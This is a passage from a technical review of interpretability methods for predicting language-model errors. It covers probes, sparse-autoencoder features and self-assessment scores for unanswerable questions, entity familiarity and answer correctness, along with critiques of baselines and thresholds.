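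With its thresholds reset, the direction significantly outperformed the classifier in 11 of 12 dataset pairs for Llama and 10 of 12 for Gemma. But the researchers report no reset for the classifier, which may have had the same problem. When neither method's threshold was reset, the direction was significantly better in 7 of 12 pairs for each model. Comparing AUROCs on the new datasets would have shown how much of the lead came from the direction itself rather than from the reset.

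The directions also transfer, to some extent, to questions without a passage. On SelfAware, which includes philosophical questions and questions without a scientific consensus, they reached F1 scores of 71% to 79% after a threshold reset. On CREPE, a set of forum questions that rest on false assumptions, they reached only 59% to 62%. Questions with false assumptions can closely resemble ordinary factual ones, which may explain the low scores.

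### What the failures look like

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 errors by hand, half from SQuAD and half from NQ. They attributed 53 to the direction itself and 26 to wrong labels. In another 12, the passage contained the answer but didn't clearly connect it to the question. For instance, one passage listed the House of Representatives offices that come with special office suites, while the question asked for the top five leadership positions. The remaining errors came from unclear grammar or typos (6) and missing article titles (3).

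The 26% figure is the share of wrong labels among the sampled errors, not among all labels. The labels were wrong for 18 of the 50 NQ errors and 8 of the 50 SQuAD errors. Llama's direction classified roughly 79% of NQ test questions correctly. If the NQ sample is representative, correcting the labels on its errors would raise that to roughly 86%.

This probably overstates the direction's performance a little, because the researchers checked only its errors. Some of its apparent successes could be cases where the direction and the label are both wrong. Checking a random sample of all predictions would give a fair estimate.

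### Answerability or a planned refusal

Lavi and colleagues always prompt the models to check whether the passage answers the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it doesn't. They read the hidden state just before the reply begins and choose the direction by how strongly it makes the models produce the token "un". The direction could therefore encode an upcoming refusal rather than the lack of an answer in the passage. Adding it to the hidden state makes the models abstain even on answerable questions, which fits an upcoming refusal at least as well as it fits a missing answer.

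The results don't fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which the direction only reflects whether the model is about to abstain. Under the same prompt, Llama abstained on 41.9% of the unanswerable RepLiQA questions, while the direction flagged 96.1% of them. So the direction flagged at least 54% of these questions even though the model answered them. On MuSiQue, by contrast, Llama abstained on 89.1% of the unanswerable questions, and the direction flagged only 77.8%.

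A subtler version is harder to rule out. An unanswerable question might make the model more inclined to refuse without making it refuse, and a probe with a well-chosen threshold could then detect unanswerable questions by measuring that inclination. Slobodkin and colleagues' plots fit this idea, because the unanswerable questions that a model answered anyway lie between the answerable questions and the ones it correctly declined.

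Their probe results, however, suggest that the probes detect more than a coming refusal. F1 was nearly the same with prompts that never mentioned abstention, where a model is less likely to be preparing a refusal. But these models had been trained on many question-answering tasks, possibly including some with unanswerable questions, and they sometimes abstained even without a hint.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, compared the two kinds of direction more directly, using impossible maths and code questions without passages. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they found a direction that separates possible from impossible questions. It was nearly orthogonal to the direction behind refusals of harmful requests, but a model could decline harmful requests and impossible questions through different mechanisms. They also made a more relevant comparison,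 with a direction based on whether the model's reply showed awareness that the question was invalid. That direction was closer to the one for impossibility, but only partly aligned with it.

Most likely, the models represent answerability and Lavi and colleagues' direction mixes it with an inclination to abstain. A cleaner test would compare the direction's scores on answerable and unanswerable questions that the model was equally likely to refuse. If the scores still separated the two groups, a planned refusal could not explain the separation. The mixture may not matter for a filter that only has to flag unanswerable questions, but it could cause errors when a change of prompt makes the model more or less willing to abstain.

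### Do sparse-autoencoder features generalise better?

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that individual features match concepts the model uses. If they do, a feature for answerability might transfer better than a probe, which can learn anything that separates the two classes in its training data.

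Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether single sparse autoencoder features could predict answerability in the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2. They used existing autoencoders with about 131,000 features and searched for the best predictors on 2,000 SQuAD examples. On new SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for ordinary linear probes on the same layer.

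They then tried both methods on four other datasets. The IDK dataset resembles SQuAD, and BoolQ has yes/no questions. In their equation dataset, the model has to calculate an expression such as n × t, but the prompt sometimes gives no value for t. Their celebrity dataset asks for the age of a person named in the prompt, either a famous actor or someone with a randomly generated name. Since the prompt never gives the age, the labels in this dataset concern the model's knowledge boundary, specifically whether it knows the person.

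Transfer was uneven for both the features and the linear probe. Several features and the probe did well on equations at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20. A few features matched the probe on IDK, while features did badly on BoolQ and the probe did badly on celebrities. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD often gave considerably worse results. Heindrich and colleagues suspect this is because BoolQ's unanswerable examples all pair a question with the passage for a similar question, which covers only one kind of unanswerability.

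When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with over 80% accuracy, but searching on SQuAD tended to pick different features. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The difficulty is therefore finding a general feature using examples from one dataset.

Heindrich and colleagues also trained ten linear probes on different samples of SQuAD questions. Their directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the new datasets varied widely. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference.

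These results look worse than Lavi and colleagues', but Heindrich and colleagues tested transfer to much more distant tasks. They also measured accuracy with a scale and offset fitted on the original dataset, so some of the failures may come from the threshold, as they did for Lavi and colleagues on MuSiQue.

### Detecting unanswerable questions without labelled failures

Another approach needs only examples of answerable questions. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, averages the hidden states of answerable prompts to get a centre point, then measures how far a new prompt's state points away from it:

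distance = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the new state and the centre, after subtracting the overall mean from both. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Each state is an average over all the prompt's tokens at the last layer.

Du tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on matched pairs of prompts, again without passages. One maths pair asks for the next prime after 29 and the next prime after the largest prime. A factual pair asks for the currency of Japan and the currency of Atlantis. In the code pairs, one expression returns a value and the other raises an error or never finishes.

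On 50 maths pairs, the distance separated answerable from unanswerable prompts with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84. It did better than searching the model's output for words such as "undefined" (0.63 to 0.73) or checking whether five sampled answers disagreed (0.30 to 0.62). The models often repeated the same wrong answer, so Du could learn little from whether the answers disagreed.

On 10 factual pairs, the AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.71, and even that is inflated because Du scores the same answerable prompts used to compute the centre, which makes them look closer to it than new ones would. For Llama, shuffling the labels and recomputing the centre produced a gap between the groups at least as large as the real one about half the time. The same bias probably inflates the maths AUROCs somewhat, but the gap there was far larger than shuffling could explain. On 30 code pairs, the AUROC was 0.77 to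 0.82, and the gap was statistically significant for only one of the three models.

Du argues that ten factual pairs were enough because the maths effect was already significant with that many. A factual effect as strong as the maths one is therefore unlikely, but a weaker one could easily have gone undetected. Du acknowledges that a trained probe or a different layer might also find a signal that this distance misses.

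Even the maths result may be due to unusual wording, which Du lists as a possible confound. Several details make this plausible. The gap was largest at layers 2 to 5, where hidden states still depend heavily on the words of the prompt. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable maths prompts were closer to the centre of the factual prompts than to that of the maths prompts. One of them replaces "17 multiplied by 19" with "17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter". This swaps a number for a phrase typical of factual questions, so the distance may measure how much a prompt looks like ordinary arithmetic. Answerable prompts with similar phrases, such as "17 multiplied by the number of days in a week", would test this.

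## Predicting before the first word whether the model knows the answer

A particular model may be unable to answer a question even when the question has a clear answer. For example, an encyclopedia article can show which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, but a model without access to the article may not have learned that fact. A system that detected this from the question alone could look up a document or pass the question to a stronger model without first generating and checking an answer.

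### Training a model to predict its own success

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues built a predictor of this kind by adding an extra output, called a value head, to language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The head turns the hidden state at the last token of the question into P(IK), the predicted share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. They also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the value head.

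Training P(IK) updated the whole network along with the head, so it may have taught the network to compute information that its hidden states did not contain before. P(IK) therefore shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, but it is weaker evidence about the original hidden states than a successful probe on a frozen model.

The table shows results for the largest model, trained either on trivia alone or on trivia, arithmetic, story completion (LAMBADA) and Python coding together. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a known question and 0 for an unknown one. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

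| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictor was well calibrated on new trivia questions. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained version gave low probabilities to nearly everything, so it did much worse than a constant guess of 0.5. Adding the other tasks to the training data fixed most of this.

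Neither version was trained on GSM8K's maths problems. Broader training still helped on them, although the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The low Brier scores on GSM8K are misleading, because the model fails most of the problems and a predictor can score well by always giving a low probability of success.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained useful material, although the training data contained only bare questions. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the rodeo question raised it from 18% to 78%. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

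The maths experiments make it unlikely that the predictor produces this pattern by raising its score whenever a prompt contains extra text. P(IK) generally rose as hints added to GSM8K problems revealed more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer wrongly raised it too, but by less, and hints copied from a different problem lowered it.

### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

To test whether P(IK) measures more than general question difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data, on TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A could answer and 0.408 on those only B could answer. Model B's averages on the same two groups were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions it could answer. If P(IK)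 measured only general difficulty, both models' averages should have been higher on the same group.

The differences are small, though, and might come from the labels. A predictor trained on A's successes can learn which topics A is good at without access to A's hidden states. The other experiment separates these explanations better by training predictors on each model's labels, starting from either model's weights. For A's labels, starting from A gave an AUROC of 0.8633 and starting from B gave 0.8631. For B's labels, starting from B gave 0.8717 and starting from A gave 0.8460.

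So a model's own weights gave no advantage in one case and an advantage of 2.6 points in the other. Any similar model given the right labels could apparently learn most of what P(IK) captures on trivia. The predictor is still just as useful for deciding when to search for a document, but these results are weak evidence that the model is examining its own knowledge.

### Estimating knowledge from a name

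Many factual questions are about a named person, place or work, and a model's knowledge of these varies a lot. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tried to predict how much a model knows about such an entity just from how it processes the name. Their probe, KEEN, predicts the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly.

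The researchers insert the name into the prompt "This document describes [name]" and read the hidden states at the name's last token in three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescale and average these states. KEEN is an ordinary linear probe on this average, except that they choose its weights to minimise the squared difference between predicted and measured accuracy.

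To measure accuracy, Gottesman and Geva wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each of 3,472 entities. Pythia 12B, for example, correctly answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington. On entities that KEEN had not trained on, its predictions correlated with measured accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. These correlations are moderately strong, and part of the gap from a perfect correlation must come from the small number of questions per entity. If a model's true accuracy on an entity is 50%, an estimate from five independent questions will typically be off by about 22 percentage points.

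The obvious alternative is to predict accuracy from how famous the entity is. The number of views of its Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy. But raw page views are a weak baseline, because correlation measures how well a straight line fits and a few entities get far more views than the rest. KEEN also did better in every case than a baseline using the logarithm of page views, but when predicting the factual accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B, its correlation was only 0.66, compared with 0.65 for the baseline.

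A fine-tuning experiment shows that KEEN tracks what is in the model's hidden states, which can differ from what the model will output. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, with a separate run for each entity. On average, accuracy on the target entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their KEEN scores barely changed. For 85 of them, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

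The researchers then moved the fine-tuned model's intermediate hidden states past most of its later layers, and accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still contained the facts, but its later layers had stopped producing them. After fine-tuning, an existing probe should therefore be checked against new answers from the model, even if the probe's scores look stable.

### Features for known and unknown names

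KEEN needs a measured accuracy for every training entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked instead for features that a sparse autoencoder had learned without labels. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers dropped the entities in between, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in practice.

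For each feature they computed

separation = (share of known names where it is active) − (share of unknown names where it is active)

They did this separately for the four types of entity and ranked each feature by its lowest separation across the types, to avoid choosing one that worked only for cities, for example. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. The best features came from the middle layers and worked for all four types. The one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the one for known names was active on the real names. Features for unknown names were also more often active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

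A later section covers how changing these features affects the model's answers. As detectors, they respond only to the name, so Ferrando and colleagues needed a different feature to predict wrong answers. They read it after the whole question, just before the reply. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73 in Gemma 2B's chat version, with refusals excluded. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", said of the cause of a fire.

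Researchers rarely know what a model saw in training, which makes this kind of work difficult. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, avoided part of the problem by using Pythia models, whose training data is public. They replaced real names with invented ones of a similar background, and searched the training data for a sample of both. The median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

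Logistic regression on the activations at the name's last token distinguished real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best on layers just before the middle of the model. The score was lowest for questions about where people were born or died. Invented names in this group appeared in the training data most often, and some may belong to real people the model had read about, so the labels there are probably noisier.

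The search covered only a sample, because the researchers had invented several names for each real one. They also used another language model to generate the names, which may have given them a recognisable style, and they report no text-only baseline to test for this. Even so, the Pythia models mostly gave specific answers about invented people and companies, where a vaguer answer such as "his hometown" would have been safe.

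In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) controlled for one such clue by giving invented and real Polish names similar numbers of tokens. Brzezinka tested twelve models on 1,200 real entities, spread evenly from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. The probes separated real from invented names in all four model families.

In Bielik and PLLuM, two model families adapted to Polish, more famous entities also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.57 between a real entity's score and its Wikipedia page views. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11, so an obscure real writer scored about as high as a famous one. A probe that distinguishes real names from invented ones almost perfectly may therefore help little with the obscure real names that users ask about.

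### Why recognising a name is not enough

A model can recognise Napoleon's name without knowing which military academy he attended. Gottesman and Geva give this example and acknowledge that KEEN can't identify which facts about Napoleon a model is missing. KEEN scores his name in a generic prompt, so every question about him gets the same score. If the model gets six out of ten of these questions right, KEEN might correctly predict 60% accuracy, but its AUROC within the ten questions is exactly 0.5.

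Reading the hidden state at the name inside a real question only partly solves this. In "What year was Napoleon crowned?", the hidden state at "Napoleon" can reflect "What year was" but not "crowned", which comes later.

A score for the name alone can still look impressive on a mixed dataset. Suppose half the questions are about famous people, and a model answers 80% of them correctly. The other half are about obscure people, and it answers 20% of those. A detector that outputs 1 for a famous name and 0 for an obscure one knows nothing about the particular facts. If we draw one correctly answered question and one incorrectly answered question at random, the correct one has the higher score with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two scores tie with probability 0.32, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is

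0.64 + 0.32 / 2 = 0.80

Many published results for predicting correctness before the model answers are close to this value. Researchers would have to compare questions about the same entity to show that a probe detects knowledge of the particular fact.

Mistakes also occur in the other direction, when a model gives the right answer about something it doesn't recognise. A model that has never read about Hungerford could still guess from the name that the town is in England. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses can affect their labels.

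Brzezinka describes an earlier study of the Bielik models in which measures of how widely activity spreads across a model's internal units separated well-known from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The same measures were much less informative about whether the model's answer would be correct.

### Hallucination risk across many tasks

A probe at the last token of the question can use information about both the entity and what is being asked about it. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) probed this position in Llama2-7B, using over 700 datasets across 15 types of task, including question answering, translation and summarisation.

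They labelled the model's responses using three automatic measures: word overlap with a reference answer, a check of whether the reference supports the response, and a score based on generated questions. A response counted as faithful only if all three were favourable, and as hallucinated only if all three were unfavourable. The labels therefore cover the clearer cases, so accuracy on everything a user might ask would probably be lower.

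The predictor was right 84.3% of the time on average, ranging from 96.0% on converting numbers to 76.9% on translation and 74.2% on dialogue. It is a small non-linear network that multiplies two transformed versions of the hidden state, so these results don't show that a linear probe would do as well. Asking Llama2 whether it could answer accurately was almost useless, because its output was nearly always yes.

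Ji and colleagues predicted Llama2's hallucinations from the hidden states of another model, Mistral-7B. Accuracy was only 1.6 to 3.8 points lower than with Llama2's own states on the four tasks they tested, which agrees with what Kadavath and colleagues found when they exchanged starting models. Another model's states therefore contain most of the same information about which requests are likely to make Llama2 hallucinate.

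The predictors transferred unevenly to new datasets and tasks. One trained on question answering was 82.6% accurate on familiar question-answering datasets but 73.3% accurate on unseen ones, so part of the higher score may come from recognising which dataset a question belongs to. The same predictor was 65.1% accurate on translation, while one trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering.

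Ji and colleagues also trained a predictor to distinguish BBC headlines published in 2020, which Llama2 had probably seen, from those published in 2024, after its release. The predictor was about 80% accurate. The two sets had similar lengths and topics, but words typical of one year could still reveal the date. Llama2 may also have forgotten the stories behind headlines it had seen.

### A correctness direction learned from trivia

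Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a strictly linear probe on whole questions. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between the TriviaQA questions it answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly, then applied that direction to five other datasets without refitting it. These datasets ask for people's birth years, the countries cities are in, simple sums, the winners of Olympic gold medals and the solutions to GSM8K problems.

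The table gives the AUROC of each model's trivia direction. The last row gives the AUROC range over the six models for a text-only baseline. This baseline is a logistic regression, also trained on TriviaQA, that uses embeddings of the question from a separate OpenAI model.

| Model | TriviaQA | Sums | Cities | Birth years | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.858 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
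| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.837 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
| Text-only baseline | 0.759–0.852 | 0.337–0.528 | 0.663–0.710 | 0.583–0.723 | 0.568–0.638 | 0.558–0.598 |

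On TriviaQA itself, the text-only baseline beat the direction in five of the six models. A stronger baseline, which used decision trees on the same embeddings, beat the direction in all six, by 3 to 11 points. So someone with thousands of labels doesn't need the hidden states to get these scores on familiar kinds of question.

The direction did better on datasets other than TriviaQA. Excluding GSM8K as well, it had a higher AUROC than both the text-only baselines and the models' stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons. Its lead over the best of these was 6 to 12 points on birth years, 7 to 22 on cities and at most 11 on medals. The paper's text gives somewhat different margins, which don't match its results table. One of the two exceptions was Llama 3.3 70B on sums, where the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913.

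Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the better transfer as evidence that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that is missing from the text. This is plausible, but the probe and the baselines differ in method as well as input. The baselines used logistic regression or decision trees, while the probe used a difference in means, which Lavi and colleagues found to transfer better than logistic regression on the same hidden states. Computing a difference in means on the text embeddings would show how much of the lead comes from the method.

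The direction might also mostly reflect fame. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers about birth years included those for Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin. Its high-scoring wrong answers included 1892 for the well-known author A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The questions in that dataset differ only in whose birth year they ask for, so familiarity with the person would be enough to produce a good AUROC. The same is true of the cities.

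The researchers prefer to call it a confidence direction, partly because questions that the models answered with "I don't know" had low scores. The models gave these replies even though the prompt urged them to answer in a fixed format. Familiarity would explain the low scores equally well if models tend to decline when they don't recognise a name.

Larger models tended to need fewer training questions. Training on 2,560 trivia questions already works as well as training on the full set, so varying the questions may matter more than adding to them. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, with cities and birth years the main exception. The trivia direction transferred best overall. The researchers suspect that some of the narrow directions pick up clues specific to one dataset.

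The threshold transfers badly, as it did for Lavi and colleagues' direction. For Ministral 8B on cities, the direction had an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy with the threshold fitted to trivia was 50.0%. A direction and threshold both fitted to cities reached 77.4% accuracy.

### Why maths problems are harder to predict

No model's trivia direction scored above about 0.60 on GSM8K, and adding more trivia questions didn't help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that recalling facts and reasoning about arithmetic may rely on different internal signals. However, the same directions reached 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so arithmetic itself is not the obstacle. GSM8K problems need several steps, and whether the model will make a mistake in a later step may not yet be determined when it has only read the question.

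The choice of layer explains some of the failure. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer on TriviaQA was 76 of 80, although scores had levelled off around the middle. Using layer 32 instead raised the trivia direction's AUROC from 0.835 to 0.979 on sums and from about 0.50 to 0.625 on GSM8K. Layer 32 was chosen using the target datasets, so these figures are somewhat optimistic, but they still support the advice to prefer an earlier layer when several score about the same.

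Directions fitted to GSM8K itself also did better, with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the trivia directions. Kadavath and colleagues' broadly trained predictor reached an AUROC of 0.752 on the same kind of problem without training on it, although they had fine-tuned a whole 52-billion-parameter model. These results suggest that the question alone gives some information about whether the model will solve a multi-step problem, but that a direction learned from trivia misses most of it. A later section covers reading the hidden states while the model works through the steps.

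### A score that needs no labels

All these predictors need graded answers. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) avoid this by asking the model whether it can answer the question accurately and reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before it replies. Their basic score, P(YES), is the probability of "Yes" when these are the only two options.

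This is closely related to a linear probe. A model computes a token's output score by multiplying the last hidden state h by a list of weights for that token, here u(YES) or u(NO). With only two options, the formula becomes

P(YES) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(YES) − u(NO))·h))

P(YES) is a logistic probe whose direction comes from the model's output weights, with no fitting. The quantity in the exponent is the logit margin between the two answers. Even if a model always replies "Yes", its margin can be larger for some questions than for others, so P(YES) can still rank them.

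Chen and colleagues extend this to a score called Internal Confidence. They apply the same output weights to hidden states at several layers and at the last few tokens of the prompt, then take a weighted average of the resulting probabilities. The last layer and last token count most, and the weighting at a distance of d layers or tokens is proportional to e^(−αd²), where α controls how fast it falls. In one test, with Llama-8B on GSM8K, the most informative state was at layer 27 and an earlier token. They still centred the average on the final state, because finding a better centre would require labels.

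For Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, plain P(YES) had an AUROC of 0.649 on TriviaQA and 0.613 on SciQ, a set of science questions. Internal Confidence, which averages over layers and tokens, scored 0.647 and 0.607, so the averaging did not improve the ranking on these datasets. It did slightly improve another measure, which is higher when the wrong answers are rejected first. On GSM8K, P(YES) scored only 0.533, while the model's uncertainty in predicting the question's words scored 0.636.

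Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trained directions reached 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. They used different models and prompts, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much labels help. A few hundred graded questions are enough for a useful difference in means, so they seem worth collecting whenever reference answers exist. P(YES) makes more sense when there are no reference answers, or as a label-free baseline that any trained probe should beat.

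Chen and colleagues use their score to decide when to retrieve documents or call a larger model, and report that this can reduce costs without hurting overall performance. Brzezinka found that a calibrated familiarity probe was competitive with other methods used before the model writes anything, but that detectors that use the finished answer predicted errors better on average.

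## Judging an answer the model has already written

P(IK) gives a question a single score, however many different answers the model samples. Once the model has written an answer, a detector can judge that answer, either by asking the model about it or by reading the hidden states the model computes while processing it. Researchers developed both approaches between 2022 and 2024, mostly on models that are now old. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on some of the early conclusions.

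### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues compute P(True) in three steps. They sample an answer at temperature 1. They then write a new prompt that repeats the question, presents the sampled answer as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. Finally, they read the probabilities the model gives to the two options. If z(A) and z(B) are the model's output scores for the options and we ignore all other tokens, then

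P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z(A) − z(B))))

A logit margin of 1 in favour of "True" gives a P(True) of 0.73.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 on the models they used for P(IK), with trivia, story completion, arithmetic, GSM8K and coding problems. Larger models were better judges in almost every case. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. The researchers take this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

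As with P(IK) on GSM8K, the Brier scores for coding problems are misleading, because nearly all the small models' answers were wrong.

Models are worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge right and wrong options from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model's probabilities were well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. On its own answers, without worked examples from the same task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Nearly all its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, including the wrong ones. Models of every size were also better at judging answers written by smaller models. A likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are necessarily answers it rates as plausible.

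Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right and wrong answers. Labeling a few examples is therefore necessary only for someone who needs usable probabilities rather than just a ranking.

### Showing the model several of its samples

P(True) improved further when the prompt also contained five answers the model had sampled to the same question. In one example, the model has to judge whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States, and the prompt lists its sampled answers as James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Kadavath and colleagues found that including the samples helped significantly on trivia, arithmetic and story completion, but less on coding and GSM8K, where answers are long.

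The paper compares the method to self-consistency, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one. In the example, Jefferson appears twice and every other name once, so counting alone would pick the right answer. Some of the improvement may come from such counting, which fails when the model keeps repeating the same mistake.

These experiments used models trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model trained further on human preferences, as most chat models now are, and its probabilities on several tests looked badly calibrated. Dividing its output scores (logits) by 2.5 largely fixed this. For example, a gap of 5 between two options' scores gives a probability of 0.993, but after the division the gap is 2 and the probability is 0.88. With two options, the division doesn't change how the probabilities rank, so their AUROC stays the same.

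### Output probabilities and hidden states

P(True) and a linear probe are mathematically similar. Like P(YES), P(True) comes from multiplying the last hidden state h by the model's own output weights, so its logit margin is (u(A) − u(B))·h. A probe replaces u(A) − u(B) with weights fitted to labelled answers. It can use any layer and any token, including those in the answer itself, and doesn't need the extra prompt.

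An advantage of P(True) is that asking the model whether the answer is true may lead it to compute something it otherwise would not. But the score depends on how the question is worded. P(True) also requires the model to process a second prompt, whereas a probe can reuse hidden states from when the model wrote the answer.

If a probe beats P(True), the hidden states may hold information that the output weights don't pick up, or the probe may have learned from its labels which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. The second explanation matters for the claims about hidden knowledge below.

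### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on a model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. They applied it to statements they supplied and to statements the model generated. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they used OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which have 32 layers each, and tried five layers from the 16th to the last. They trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising facts about one topic.

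Their classifier is a nonlinear network that passes the hidden state through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Both models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the classifier has over a million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Because it is nonlinear, it can learn rules that no single direction captures, such as "true if exactly one of these two features is present". Its success shows that the hidden states contain information about truth, but not that a truth direction exists.

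### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

For each question they write two versions of the text, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and take the hidden state at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two states is the last word itself. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". CCS chooses the probe's weights to minimise the average over all questions of

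(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The first term alone would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the second term is small only when the probe gives one version a probability near 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The final prediction averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 in favour of "Yes". But swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss, so CCS can separate the answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues report whichever labelling is more accurate. Because this uses the test labels for one binary choice, a useless direction would score slightly above 50% on average. They also describe a way to make the choice without labels.

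"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe trained without labels, on six models and ten datasets, including sentiment classification, topic classification and factual questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models; the sixth was left out because it had been trained on most of the datasets. Reading the answer from the models' output probabilities, after balancing the two answers, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, a gain of 12.5 points over CCS, compared with the 4 points CCS gained over the output probabilities.

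In one test, the prompt began with incorrectly answered questions, meant to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on its hidden states rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the prompt had made the output worse without removing the information that CCS was reading.

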